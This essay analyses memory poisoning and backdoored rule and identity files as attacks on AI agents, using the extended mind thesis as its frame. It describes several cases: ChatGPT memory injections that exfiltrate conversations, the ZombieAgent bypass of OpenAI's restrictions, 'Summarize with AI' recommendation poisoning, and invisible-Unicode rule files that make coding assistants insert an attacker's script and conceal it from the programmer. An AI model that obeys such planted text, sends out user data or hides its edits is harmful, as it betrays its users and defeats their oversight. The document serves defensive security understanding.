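# Memory poisoning and backdoored rule files as attacks on an AI agent's values

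## What does an AI agent store outside its model, and why might that be part of its mind?

In a memory poisoning attack, someone gets an artificial intelligence (AI) agent to store text that will serve the attacker in later sessions. An attacker can similarly backdoor a rule file, which a coding assistant loads before it starts work, by slipping instructions into it. Both attacks work because many current assistants keep notes, standing instructions and sometimes a description of their own character in ordinary text files, which their software gives to the language model at the start of each new session. Anyone who can get text into these files can therefore influence what the agent does long afterward.

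One can describe these attacks as deceiving the agent, which reads something false or unauthorised and acts on it. But Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The Extended Mind* that a notebook can hold part of a person's mind if it does for that person what memory does for other people. If the same is true of an agent's files, an attacker who plants an instruction there may have changed the agent's values rather than deceived it.

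### What the model lacks

A large language model is a trained neural network that takes a sequence of text and continues it. Its knowledge and habits of response lie in its weights, the numbers set during training. An agent is the model plus the software, which engineers call the harness, that gives it tools, stored files and repeated sessions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) likewise describes an agentic model as a language model plus a harness, which builds the model's input, processes its answers, calls outside tools and keeps track of state.

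Conversation does not change a model's weights. Each session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also starts with a fresh context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one time. Anything the agent needs to know from an earlier session therefore has to be stored outside the model and supplied again as text.

Developers have moved a good deal out of the network for this reason. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews the trend and credits many of the largest gains in reliability to changes around the model, such as lasting memory and reusable written procedures. In one example, an agent has to add a feature to a large codebase. Stored project notes supply the background and written skill documents supply the team's conventions, while the model may stay the same.

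### From a remark to an action

Anthropic's documentation gives a harmless example of how an instruction becomes a stored memory. A programmer who prefers pnpm to npm (both install packages of JavaScript code) asks Claude Code always to use pnpm. The agent writes the preference to its "auto memory", a folder on the programmer's machine. Each project has its own folder, with an index called MEMORY.md and a separate topic file for each memory, all in plain text that the programmer can open, edit or delete.

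Claude Code deletes a session's transcript after a retention period but exempts the memory files, so a note can outlast the conversation that produced it. Claude Code stamps memory files with the time of the last write, which shows how recent a note is but not who prompted it.

When the programmer next opens a session on the project, Claude Code copies the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first, into the context window. The topic files stay on disk until the agent opens one. If the programmer now asks for a new library, the model receives the request together with the line about pnpm and produces a pnpm command, which the harness runs. Nobody mentioned pnpm in this session or retrained the model, so without the stored line the agent might as easily have run npm.

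Other products differ in when they load memory into the model's context. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, a guide to the company's Hermes Agent, describes memory as a frozen snapshot that the harness takes once, at the start of a session, and places in the system prompt. The system prompt is the text that a product puts ahead of the conversation to set the model's general behaviour. Even when everything works as intended, a note that the agent saves halfway through a session goes to disk at once but enters the system prompt only at the start of the next session, so its effect can be delayed until then.

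An agent may also save memories without being asked. ChatGPT originally saved memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip. OpenAI says that in April 2025 it added a background process called "dreaming", in which ChatGPT draws on the chat history to curate memories by itself. OpenAI lists sources beneath some personalised replies (a past chat, a saved memory, a connected email) but warns that the list may omit some of what shaped the answer.

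### Three kinds of file

The pnpm note is a memory entry, a note from one session that the harness supplies to the model in later ones. Rule files and identity files are also stored text, and they reach the model in much the same way. A rule file, often named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, is a project file of standing instructions that a coding assistant loads before it works. An identity file states an agent's persona, principles and operating rules. The best-known example is SOUL.md in OpenClaw, a personal agent that users can connect to their files and messaging accounts.

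| | Usual author | Scope | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory entry | The agent, on request or unprompted | One user or one project | Facts, preferences, corrections |
| Rule file | The user, a colleague or the project's maintainers | Usually everyone who works on the project | Commands, conventions, "always do X" rules |
| Identity file | A starter template, then the user or the agent | Every session, whatever the task | Persona, tone, boundaries |

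A user who relies on a rule file is trusting whoever wrote it. Teams share these files through version control, the system that tracks and distributes changes to code, so a programmer who downloads a project also downloads instructions from people they may never have met. Anthropic's Claude Code partly accounts for this by asking the user for approval the first time a project's rule file tries to import text from outside the working directory. It generally doesn't ask for rule files in the user's own home directory.

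Agents also differ in who edits their identity files. In Hermes Agent, the user edits SOUL.md and the agent's memory tool never changes it. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* invites the agent to revise the file as it learns who it is. The template also includes a request to tell the user about any revision, the sentence "These files are your memory", and boundaries such as not leaking private things into shared spaces. A file's name does not reliably show its role. AGENTS.md holds a project's instructions in Hermes Agent, but in OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* it holds the agent's own operating rules, and so belongs with the identity files.

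None of these files can enforce anything the way a password or a permission setting can. Anthropic describes rule files and memories as "context, not enforced configuration". Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt, and if two instructions conflict, the model may follow either. To be certain of blocking an action, a company has to use settings that the software enforces whatever the model decides. Hermes Agent and OpenClaw place their files more prominently, inside the system prompt. According to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime*, the harness inserts them on the first turn of each new session. Even there, a file that lists tools does not control which tools exist. A stored line's influence comes entirely from the model's tendency to follow text in that position. That tendency is strong enough to make the files useful, and an attacker can exploit it too.

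### Instructions and data in one stream

A model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The harness joins the system prompt, the stored files, the user's request and the text of any web page into this sequence. It can mark where each part begins, but the marks are also tokens, and the model has only learned, more or less reliably, to take them into account. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on the underlying reason, which is that the model simply predicts the most likely next token from the text so far.

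Indirect prompt injection exploits this. An attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or a document, and the agent follows them. *Artificial intelligence prompt injection*, from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with direct injection, in which the attacker types into the chat. The Record, a news outlet, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the screening software to approve the application. The recruiter doesn't see the sentence, but the model receives it in the same stream of text as the recruiter's request and may treat it as part of its task.

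The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the NCSC argues that the comparison is misleading because a language model doesn't enforce any separation between instructions and data. Developers can train models to prefer real instructions, highlight which text is data, or try to detect attacks, but all of these add a distinction to "a technology that inherently does not distinguish between the two". The agency prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without those privileges manipulates into acting for them.

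An injected instruction normally stops affecting an agent once the page that carried it leaves the context window. But if the instruction causes the agent to save a note to its own files, the harness will load that note next time alongside the user's genuine preferences, in the same format and position. Attackers have done this to chatbot memories, and they have also written instructions directly into rule files and identity files. A planted entry, meaning any attacker-written content in such a file, reaches the model the same way the pnpm preference did.

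### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers argued that what a piece of information does matters more than where it is stored when deciding whether it is part of a mind. They began with Tetris, a computer game in which the player fits falling shapes into slots. A player can rotate a shape in imagination, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 300, including the time to choose the button. Players press the button partly to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagined a future player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Most people would count the implant's work as thinking. The computer performs the same rotation when the player presses the button, and excluding it merely because it is outside the skull would assume the point in dispute.

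Clark and Chalmers drew from such cases what philosophers now call the parity principle: when a part of the world functions as a process that we would readily call cognitive if it took place in the head, it is part of the cognitive process. The philosopher Gertler separates this claim about processing from a second, more contentious claim that particular beliefs can lie outside the brain. It is the second claim that bears on stored files, and Clark and Chalmers support it with the story of Otto.

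Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere and consults routinely. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address, and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto, too, believed the museum was there before he looked it up.

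Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto has a belief about where the museum is even before he looks up the address in his notebook. Saying that he believes only that the address is in the notebook, and forms a belief about the museum when he reads it, would in their view add an extra step to the explanation of everything he does and explain nothing more. We don't explain Inga's walk by citing beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto inside his skin but once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, and they argue that the best explanation is that he believes the museum is there. Such cases are ordinary in software, where two users can run identical copies of a model with different files and get different behaviour.

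Clark and Chalmers also address the remaining differences between Otto and Inga. Somebody could steal Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. Otto retrieves information more slowly than Inga, but a person with a slow biological memory still has beliefs. Otto has to see the page, whereas Inga just remembers. They answer that if Otto and the notebook form one system, reading it is more like information flowing within that system than like perceiving something outside it.

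They did not think that every written record qualifies. Four features of Otto's case make it a clear one:

1. Constant availability: the notebook is always there, and Otto rarely acts without it where it would be relevant.
2. Easy access: he can get at the information without difficulty.
3. Automatic endorsement: he accepts what he finds as soon as he finds it.
4. Past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

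Clark and Chalmers say that the first three features "certainly play a crucial role", but they call the fourth's status "arguable" because a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. In a footnote, they leave open whether to drop history from the account of belief or give it a minor part, with present features mattering most. They also ask whether Otto would believe what he read in a notebook that someone had tampered with, a case very close to that of the planted entry, but they give no definite answer.

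The third condition seems too strict. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, a blog post, describes a man whose memory for names is perfect but who distrusts it and never relies on it. Under the third condition, his recollections would not count as memories.

Philosophers also disagree about the thesis itself. Functionalists have less reason than most to resist it, because they define a mental state by its causes and effects rather than by its material. Weiskopf (2008), in *Patrolling the Mind's Boundaries*, points out that they were already committed to the possibility of beliefs and desires outside the body. The open question is whether any actual external state has the right causes and effects. Baker, in *Persons and the Extended-Mind Thesis*, accepts that non-biological parts can be essential to cognitive processing, but rejects the idea that a person expands to include their tools. She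 wants to keep the view that beliefs belong to enduring subjects with integrated bodies.

### From beliefs to values

Clark and Chalmers's argument about Otto's notebook, which holds an address, concerns belief. They mention desire only in passing, suggesting that a waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite meals might hold some of the customer's beliefs about those meals, and perhaps even some of his desires. Applying the idea to values goes further than they did.

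An agent's values can be defined by their function, as standing dispositions to rank outcomes and choose among actions across many tasks. An observer can look for them in the agent's choices, especially where two aims conflict, without deciding whether the agent is conscious. Clark and Chalmers likewise separated cognition from consciousness, noting that much of human cognition, such as memory retrieval, is unconscious.

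Most of what agents store is not a value by this definition. A note that certain tests need a local database is like a belief. The pnpm preference ranks two actions, but only in one narrow kind of task. OpenClaw's rule against leaking private things into shared spaces is a much better candidate, since it applies to mail, chat and documents and can override other aims. If the agent's disposition to protect privacy depends partly on that line in the file, the agent has what one may call extended values, which lie partly in stored files and partly in the model's weights.

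The definition of an agent does not alone settle whether its files are part of its mind. Engineers count the files as part of the agent, but they also count its logs and its list of tools, and nobody would call those its values. Zhou and colleagues cite Clark and Chalmers for the insight that the boundary between agent and environment is a design choice, but explicitly decline the stronger claims about what a mind is. Those stronger claims are the ones that matter for the attacks. Clark and Chalmers foresaw that interfering with someone's surroundings might in some cases have the same moral significance as interfering with the person.

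If parity holds for an agent's stored files, so that a line in a file plays the role an internal disposition would play, then a planted entry that sets a standing priority changes the agent's values. One can reject this conclusion by showing that the files don't meet the conditions that Otto's notebook meets. One can also dispute the conditional itself by arguing that, although the file is part of the agent's mind, the attacker planted a false belief there, for instance about what the user wants, and left the agent's aims unchanged.

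## How have attackers planted lasting instructions in chatbot memory?

In 2024, soon after OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory that lasts between conversations, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that outsiders could write to it. His attacks, and a later one by a security company, were demonstrations. The researchers reported them to OpenAI and described no real victims. In February 2026, Microsoft published evidence that ordinary businesses were trying to get their names into people's chatbot memories so that the chatbots would recommend them.

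### False memories in ChatGPT

In 2024, ChatGPT saved memories by calling a tool, normally at the user's request, and the harness added them to the end of the system prompt in later conversations. OpenAI turned this feature on by default. In *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, Rehberger tested whether text from someone other than the user could also make the model call the tool.

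Rehberger tried three routes. The first was a connected app, which let ChatGPT read a user's documents in Google Drive or Microsoft OneDrive. He put a list of instructions in a Google document and referred to the document in a chat. ChatGPT saved each instruction as a separate memory and used those memories in a new conversation. The second route was an uploaded file. When he asked ChatGPT to analyse an image that contained instructions, it saved those to memory too.

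The third route, web browsing, was harder. ChatGPT fetched the page that Rehberger had prepared but did not call the memory tool. With different wording, he got it to save memories from a web page a few times, though unreliably. This ruled out his first suspicion, that OpenAI's software now blocked tools once outside text had entered a conversation, which would have been a firm control. He concluded that the protection probably depended on a language model's judgement about the text. He found no equivalent protection for images or connected apps.

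The false facts in these demonstrations were mostly trivial, such as that the user loved ice cream and cookies. But Rehberger could plant dozens at once and could also make ChatGPT delete all its memories. ChatGPT displayed a "Memory updated" notice, which an attentive user could click to see what had changed. An odd memory didn't prove an attack, though, because ChatGPT sometimes called its tools for no good reason.

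Rehberger reported the problem in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability.

### A memory that copied later conversations

Rehberger then combined false memories with an older way of getting data out of ChatGPT. When a chatbot displays an image from the web, the user's app requests it from the server that hosts it, and an attacker who controls that server can read any text the request carries. Rehberger had reported this to OpenAI in April 2023. That December, OpenAI added a check on whether an address was safe to display, but only to the web version of ChatGPT. The iPhone app remained vulnerable, and in 2024 OpenAI released new apps for Android and macOS with the same gap.

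On its own, the image trick affected one conversation. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, published in September 2024, describes what happened when Rehberger stored it:

- **Entry point:** the user asks ChatGPT to look at an untrusted web page or document, which contains hidden instructions.
- **Storage:** ChatGPT saves a memory entry with a standing instruction to send out the conversation by means of an image.
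- **Reloading:** the harness supplies that entry at the start of every new conversation.
- **Effect:** the attacker's server receives what the user types and what ChatGPT replies, while the image itself can be invisible.

Rehberger sent OpenAI a complete demonstration in June 2024. OpenAI fixed the macOS app that September, and he presented the attack at a conference on September 20. The fix used an address check to stop data from leaving the app, though some information could still leak past the check. Websites and documents could also still write to memory, according to Embrace The Red.

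The fix therefore changed what ChatGPT could do but did not block the route by which the instruction had entered its memory. A malicious entry already in a user's memory would presumably have remained there after the update, and the harness would have kept loading it. Whether the entry did any harm then depended on whether the software offered another way to send data out.

### ZombieAgent

By autumn 2025, ChatGPT could connect to many more outside services, including Gmail, Outlook, Slack and GitHub. OpenAI had also added restrictions to keep memory and outside data apart. Once ChatGPT had used a connected service in a chat, it could not use memory in the same chat. It could not open an attacker's web address stored in memory, and it could no longer add text to an address it was given, a method earlier leaks had relied on.

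*ZombieAgent* describes how Radware researcher Zvika Babo got around all three restrictions. The first worked in only one direction, so a chat could still use memory first and then a connected service. Files the user shared could still create, change or delete memories. Babo wrote a file that planted two standing rules. Whenever the user sent a message, ChatGPT was to look for a particular email from the attacker and follow the instructions in it. It was also to save any sensitive information the user mentioned.

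The user had to share the file only once. From then on, ChatGPT consulted its memory and carried out the attacker's task before answering the user. The rule about the email needed no web address, because the email could supply the addresses, and Babo had found a way to leak data through them without altering them. The memory entry also did not have to include the attacker's task, so an attacker could presumably change the task later by sending a different email. Rehberger had already remarked that a planted memory could in principle let an attacker update instructions.

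Radware also altered a medical history that ChatGPT had stored, which led the chatbot to give misleading and harmful medical advice. ChatGPT relied on the altered record as it would have relied on an accurate one, so the attack needed no command or secret transmission.

Babo reported the attack on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Radware's account doesn't explain what the fix changed, so it is unclear whether OpenAI restricted writing to memory or again only blocked the route for sending data out. OpenAI also offers an optional Lockdown Mode that limits ChatGPT's connections to outside services. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported in November 2026 that researchers at the security company Check Point had bypassed it, after which OpenAI patched the flaw.

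### The "Summarize with AI" button

The businesses in Microsoft's study used a much simpler method. Most major chatbots support web links that open the chatbot with a prompt already filled in, and many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button that works this way. On some sites, the button's prompt includes the summary request along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first in future. The chatbot runs the whole prompt immediately. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning.

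In this attack, the instruction arrives as the user's own message, whereas Rehberger's arrived inside a document, an image or a web page, which a sufficiently careful system could treat as untrusted. Reflectiz, which monitors websites for hidden threats, notes in its later report *AI Recommendation Poisoning* that the instruction therefore bypasses defences designed to catch instructions in retrieved web content. The chatbot has little reason to doubt that the user wants the company remembered, since the user clicked the button and the request came from their account.

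Microsoft's researchers spent 60 days reviewing AI-related links in email traffic. They counted 50 distinct prompts (the study's summary gives "over 50") from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services and software. The links targeted Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. Every prompt included wording meant to make its effect last. All of them came from real businesses, and Microsoft found no hackers or scammers behind them.

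Many of the prompts were instructions to treat a website as an authority on its subject, such as cryptocurrency or event planning. The most aggressive ones contained complete marketing copy, including product features and selling points, for the chatbot to store. One promoted a web address that was easy to confuse with that of a well-known site. Another came from a security company.

Few of these businesses needed technical skill. Microsoft traced the practice to free, ready-made tools, including CiteMET, a code package that adds the buttons to a website, and AI Share URL Creator, a web page that generates the links. Their makers advertised them as a form of search engine optimisation, which aims to make web pages rank higher in search results. Microsoft thinks so many unrelated companies adopted the same tactic because these tools were available.

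### What the study could not show

Microsoft's count of links does not show how many people clicked them, how many chatbots saved the requested memories, or whether any later answer changed as a result. Microsoft acknowledges that the effect varied between chatbots and over time. It has added protections to its own Copilot, and in multiple cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The study's stories of harm are illustrations, including the opening one, in which a finance chief commits millions to a fictitious cloud supplier because of a poisoned recommendation.

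The closest it comes to evidence of storage is a demonstration with an invented productivity website. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes the screenshots. The prompt behind the button included the claim that the site was the best source of productivity advice. The chatbot turned this claim into a fact about the user by saving an entry, dated 29 January 2026 and labelled "Interests", that recorded the site as the user's preferred source. Nobody reading the entry later, including the user, could have told from its wording that a company had written the original prompt.

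One demonstration can't establish how often this happens, but chatbots do commonly save inferences about their users to memory. UNIAN's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача*, a Ukrainian news report, covers a study of chat archives that 80 ChatGPT users had obtained under European data protection law. The researchers found 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the users, and ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without being asked. When one user asked for bands similar to Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. OpenAI has changed the memory system since the researchers collected their data. Still, the figures give reason to doubt Microsoft's advice to delete any memory you don't remember creating, since these users might have had to delete nearly everything.

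It is also unclear whether a stored advertisement would help the advertiser. *The Injection Paradox* (2026) reports an experiment that did not involve memory, in which a promotional instruction hidden in one of 40 documents made GPT models recommend a brand more often but made Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus recommend it less often.

Others have overstated the result despite these gaps. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. Its automatically generated entry, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, misreports more than 50 prompts as more than 50 companies. It also counts the harm as having already happened because Microsoft tracked real attempts to bias chatbots, but Microsoft's data don't establish that anyone received a biased answer.

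### Reports after February 2026

Reflectiz found the buttons on live websites. A company that sells software for managing users' consent to data collection had summary buttons for four chatbots on its blog. Without the reader's consent, the prompt behind them also asked the chatbot to mark the article as a source of expertise for future use. A web-security company had put "ask AI" buttons on every page where it compared itself with competitors. A customer who clicked one for a second opinion would get a summary based solely on the company's own page, and the prompt would also ask the chatbot to save the company's website as a trusted source on security.

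Reflectiz sensibly distinguishes this from ordinary marketing. A payment company's button that asks a chatbot how the company makes transfers so fast is a leading question, but it affects only one answer, while a request to remember the company is meant to affect answers to later questions too. Reflectiz also found plugins for WordPress, the popular website software, that supply such buttons with prompts designed to influence memory. Its evidence has the same limit as Microsoft's, because it read the code behind the buttons but did not follow what the chatbots stored. Its statement that the effect "lasts indefinitely" therefore goes beyond what it observed. Reflectiz also sells a product that detects these links.

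Google studied prompt injection on the public web more broadly, whether or not it involved memory. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion pages a month, for known injection phrases. They used Google's Gemini model to classify each match by intent, then checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, and businesses trying to get chatbots to promote them. Few matches were attempts to steal data, and most of those were crude. The researchers saw no significant use of the advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025. But matches classified as malicious grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

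Google's scan probably provides little evidence about the summary buttons. It looked for phrases such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, which a polite request to remember a website might not contain. It also left out most social media. The scan does suggest that attacks like Rehberger's and Radware's, which secretly send out a user's data, were still rare on ordinary web pages in early 2026.

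In July, Digital Trends' *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI's memory* reported on GhostWriter, a laboratory attack from New Mexico State University. The researchers planted false memories more often than they got agents to act on them. In August, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* covered a scenario from the security company Forcepoint in which an agent saves hidden text from a web page as a fact and relies on it weeks later in an unrelated task.

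### Four kinds of planted content

Security researchers often classify these attacks by how the text gets in. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) sorts them by who writes the memory entry and how the bias and the instruction to keep it reach that writer. Sometimes the attacker has direct access to the memory store and writes the entry. In Rehberger's and Radware's attacks, and in Microsoft's demonstration, the agent wrote it. The route matters for blocking an attack, but two entries that arrive by the same route can have very different effects. Sorting entries by content is more useful for judging whether an attack alters an agent's values.

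| Kind of content | Documented example | Intended effect in later sessions |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about the user | False likes; an altered medical history | The agent tailors its answers to a false picture of the user |
| A claim that a source is trustworthy | Most of the prompts that Microsoft printed | The agent gives that source's statements more weight |
| A preference for a company | Prompts asking a chatbot to recommend a company first | The agent ranks the company above its rivals |
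| A standing command | Copying conversations to a server; obeying an attacker's emails | The agent carries out the act whatever the user has asked for |

A false fact about the user can be dangerous even if the agent still aims to help. In the medical example, the agent gives advice suited to a history the user doesn't have.

A claim that a source is trustworthy has wider effects because it influences how the agent judges other claims. Microsoft points out that a trusted website may have comment sections or forums, and that the chatbot might also trust what strangers post there. So a company that only wanted more recommendations could make its customers' chatbots easier for others to manipulate.

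A preference for a company is closer to a value, though it is as narrow as the pnpm preference. It can also be hard to separate from factual claims. Some companies tried to plant marketing copy, which consisted of statements about a product, for the same reason that others directly asked the chatbot to recommend them.

The kind of content can also change when the agent saves it. In Microsoft's demonstration, the prompt contained a claim about a website, but the agent stored a fact about the user's preferences. Someone who examined only the prompt would classify the attack differently from someone who examined only the memory entry. The four kinds also leave out deletion, which Rehberger demonstrated in 2024. Erasing a user's instruction to keep certain matters private plants nothing, but it may still change how the agent behaves.

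Standing commands have the broadest reach of the four because they apply in every conversation. The ones that Rehberger and Radware planted concerned particular acts, such as sending out a conversation or reading an email. Neither stored a statement that the user's privacy matters less than the attacker's wishes, but an agent that carried out their commands would act as if that were true.

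## How have rule files and identity files been turned against agents?

To attack ChatGPT's memory, Rehberger and Babo first had to get the chatbot to save something. An attacker who poisons a rule file can skip that step, because the coding assistant already treats the file as instructions. In March 2025, Pillar Security used a poisoned rule file to make two popular coding assistants add an attacker's code to a web page without telling the programmer. Academic researchers have since measured how often such attacks succeed, and the security company Zenity has demonstrated an attack that reached OpenClaw's identity file. Outsiders have also tried poisoned rule files on real projects.

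### Shared files that few people check

Programmers often copy rules from public collections instead of writing their own. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took the rule files for an experiment in *Your AI, My Shell* from one such collection on the code-sharing website GitHub. More than 33,000 users had bookmarked the collection, and about 2,800 had made their own copies (forks). Other rule files come with downloaded projects.

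In most projects, someone reviews a change to the program's code before it is accepted, but rule files tend to get less attention. Karliner (2025) says in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, Pillar's account of its attack, that people take them for harmless configuration data. Tenable, another security company, says that most teams treat an assistant's configuration files as a matter of personal preference. Both companies sell security products, but the lack of checks is easy to confirm for skills, the written procedures that an agent loads for particular tasks. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* that a person needs only a text file and a week-old GitHub account to publish one. They cite a scan of 3,984 public skills by the security company Snyk, which found critical security problems in 13.4% of them.

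An attacker's instruction also looks normal in these files. A well-trained model has some reason to be suspicious of a command in the middle of a web page, since web pages don't normally contain instructions for it. Rule files normally do, so the attacker only has to write something that could pass for a project rule.

### The Rules File Backdoor

Pillar's attack exploits a difference between what a person sees and what a model receives. Unicode, the standard computers use to store text as numbered characters, includes some characters with no visible shape. Many of these have ordinary uses, such as marking where text changes direction between English and Arabic, but an attacker can also use them to encode a whole message. The harness passes the hidden message to the model with the rest of the text, and the model can read it.

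Karliner's team wrote a rule file that looked like advice on building web pages but contained further instructions in invisible characters. They then asked Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, for a simple web page. Cursor produced the page but added a line that loaded a script from a site the attacker controlled. Any visitor's browser would have run that script. Pillar filmed the same attack on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot.

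SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file* describes the hidden text in general terms. In it, the attacker told the assistant to add the script to every file, falsely claimed that company policy required this and that the script would make the project more secure, and ordered the assistant not to mention the script in its replies.

Both assistants added the script and did not mention it in their replies. Karliner says this leaves "no trace in the chat history or coding logs". A programmer could still have found the script by reading the page's code closely, but not by relying on the assistant's summary.

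A project's maintainers might not have caught the poisoned rule file either. Outsiders usually propose changes through a pull request, which the maintainers inspect before accepting. Pillar found that GitHub's pull request pages didn't display the hidden characters, so a maintainer could have read the file and approved it without seeing them.

Once a project contains the file, it affects every later session in which a team member's assistant loads it. Karliner reports that the malicious instructions often survive when someone forks the project, and removing them from the original would not automatically remove them from existing forks. The attack can also harm people who never use an AI assistant but visit a website or install a program that one helped to write. Rehberger's planted memory, by contrast, affected one person's ChatGPT account.

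Pillar's evidence consists of demonstrations with a simple request, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often it does.

### Cursor's and GitHub's replies

Pillar reported the problem to Cursor on 26 February 2025. Cursor replied on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility. Pillar sent a more detailed demonstration the next day, but Cursor maintained that the vulnerability was not on its side. Pillar contacted GitHub on 12 March, and GitHub replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions.

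GitHub's answer is reasonable for the code, because a programmer can read the added line before accepting it. It is much weaker for the rule file, because users can hardly be responsible for reviewing text that GitHub's review page did not show them.

GitHub (2025) partly addressed this problem on 1 May 2025, when it announced that its website would display a warning on any file containing hidden Unicode text. The announcement referred readers to Pillar's research and advised them to open such a file in an editor that reveals the characters and check whether they are needed. The warning helps people who view the file on the website, but the announcement didn't mention any change to what Copilot reads. The warning also doesn't address malicious instructions written in visible text.

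### How often poisoned rule files worked

Liu and colleagues left their instructions visible. They built AIShellJack, an automated system that tests whether poisoned rule files make coding assistants run harmful commands. It has 314 planted instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods that real intruders use. The commands come from an open library that companies use to test their own defences. The researchers removed words such as "steal" from the descriptions and presented each command as a routine part of the job.

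The researchers chose five rule files for different kinds of programming and matched each with a real open-source project. In each trial, AIShellJack planted one instruction in the rule file, opened the project in a new editor window, and asked the assistant to refactor the code (reorganise it without changing what it does). It then recorded every command the assistant ran. The researchers had set both editors, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, to run commands without asking for approval.

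With Cursor choosing the model automatically, the attack success rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across the five projects. On one of these, a TypeScript project, the researchers also compared editors and models:

| Editor | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
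| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

(The paper elsewhere gives 73.9% for Cursor with Gemini.) The range of 41% to 84% in the paper's summary therefore combines the lowest figure from this comparison with the highest from the five projects. The same model was much more vulnerable in Cursor than in Copilot, so the harness evidently matters as well as the model.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if the assistant ran a command that matched the attacker's aim, even if it didn't finish the job. Including unfinished attacks made little difference. Two of the researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand. The automatic scoring was right 99.1% of the time, and 89.6% of the successful attacks had fully carried out the intended action.

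In a smaller test with 20 of the planted instructions, the researchers varied what the programmer asked for. Between 15 and 19 of the attacks worked with each request. When the programmer asked for the same task without mentioning the rule file, Cursor found the file by itself and 18 attacks worked. The wording of the planted text mattered far more. When the researchers removed most of what presented the command as a required part of the work, at most one of the 20 attacks succeeded. So Cursor mostly ran commands that seemed to belong to the task.

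Removing the assistant's ability to run commands did not stop the attacks. In another 314 trials, the planted text contained instructions to put the harmful command into the project's own code, and the assistant followed them in 277 (88.2%). A programmer who later ran the project would have run the command too, without seeing any request for approval.

These figures describe products from mid-2025, and newer models may behave differently. AIShellJack ran each trial only once. Trials lasted at most three minutes, so the experiment measured what a poisoned rule file does within one session. It is reasonable to infer that the file would have a similar effect in later sessions, because the harness reloads it, but AIShellJack did not test this.

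Some of the planted instructions were meant to give an attacker lasting access to the computer, for instance by scheduling a job to run later. These instructions succeeded in 62.7% of trials with Cursor's automatic setting. Zenity later used a scheduled job to keep control of an identity file.

### OpenClaw and SOUL.md

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs continuously on the user's computer. The user sends it requests through a chat service such as Slack, WhatsApp or Telegram, and it can carry them out by running commands, editing files, or working with the user's email, calendar and documents. It has whatever permissions the user gave it during setup. Users can add skills from a public registry called ClawHub, and OpenClaw can also read and post on Moltbook, a social network for bots.

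An agent with general permission to edit files can also edit the ones that shape its own behaviour. OpenClaw's template includes an invitation for the agent to revise one of these files, SOUL.md.

In *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* (2026), Zenity Labs tested what an outsider could do with this arrangement. It found no protection in OpenClaw designed to detect instructions hidden in emails, documents or web pages, and concluded that OpenClaw mostly relied on the model's training to ignore them.

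In Zenity's scenario, an employee has connected OpenClaw to the company's Slack and Google accounts. The agent processes a document that starts as normal business text but contains hidden instructions further down. The agent follows them and opens a new chat channel that belongs to the attacker, who can then send it requests just as the user would. Zenity did not publish the wording of the instructions.

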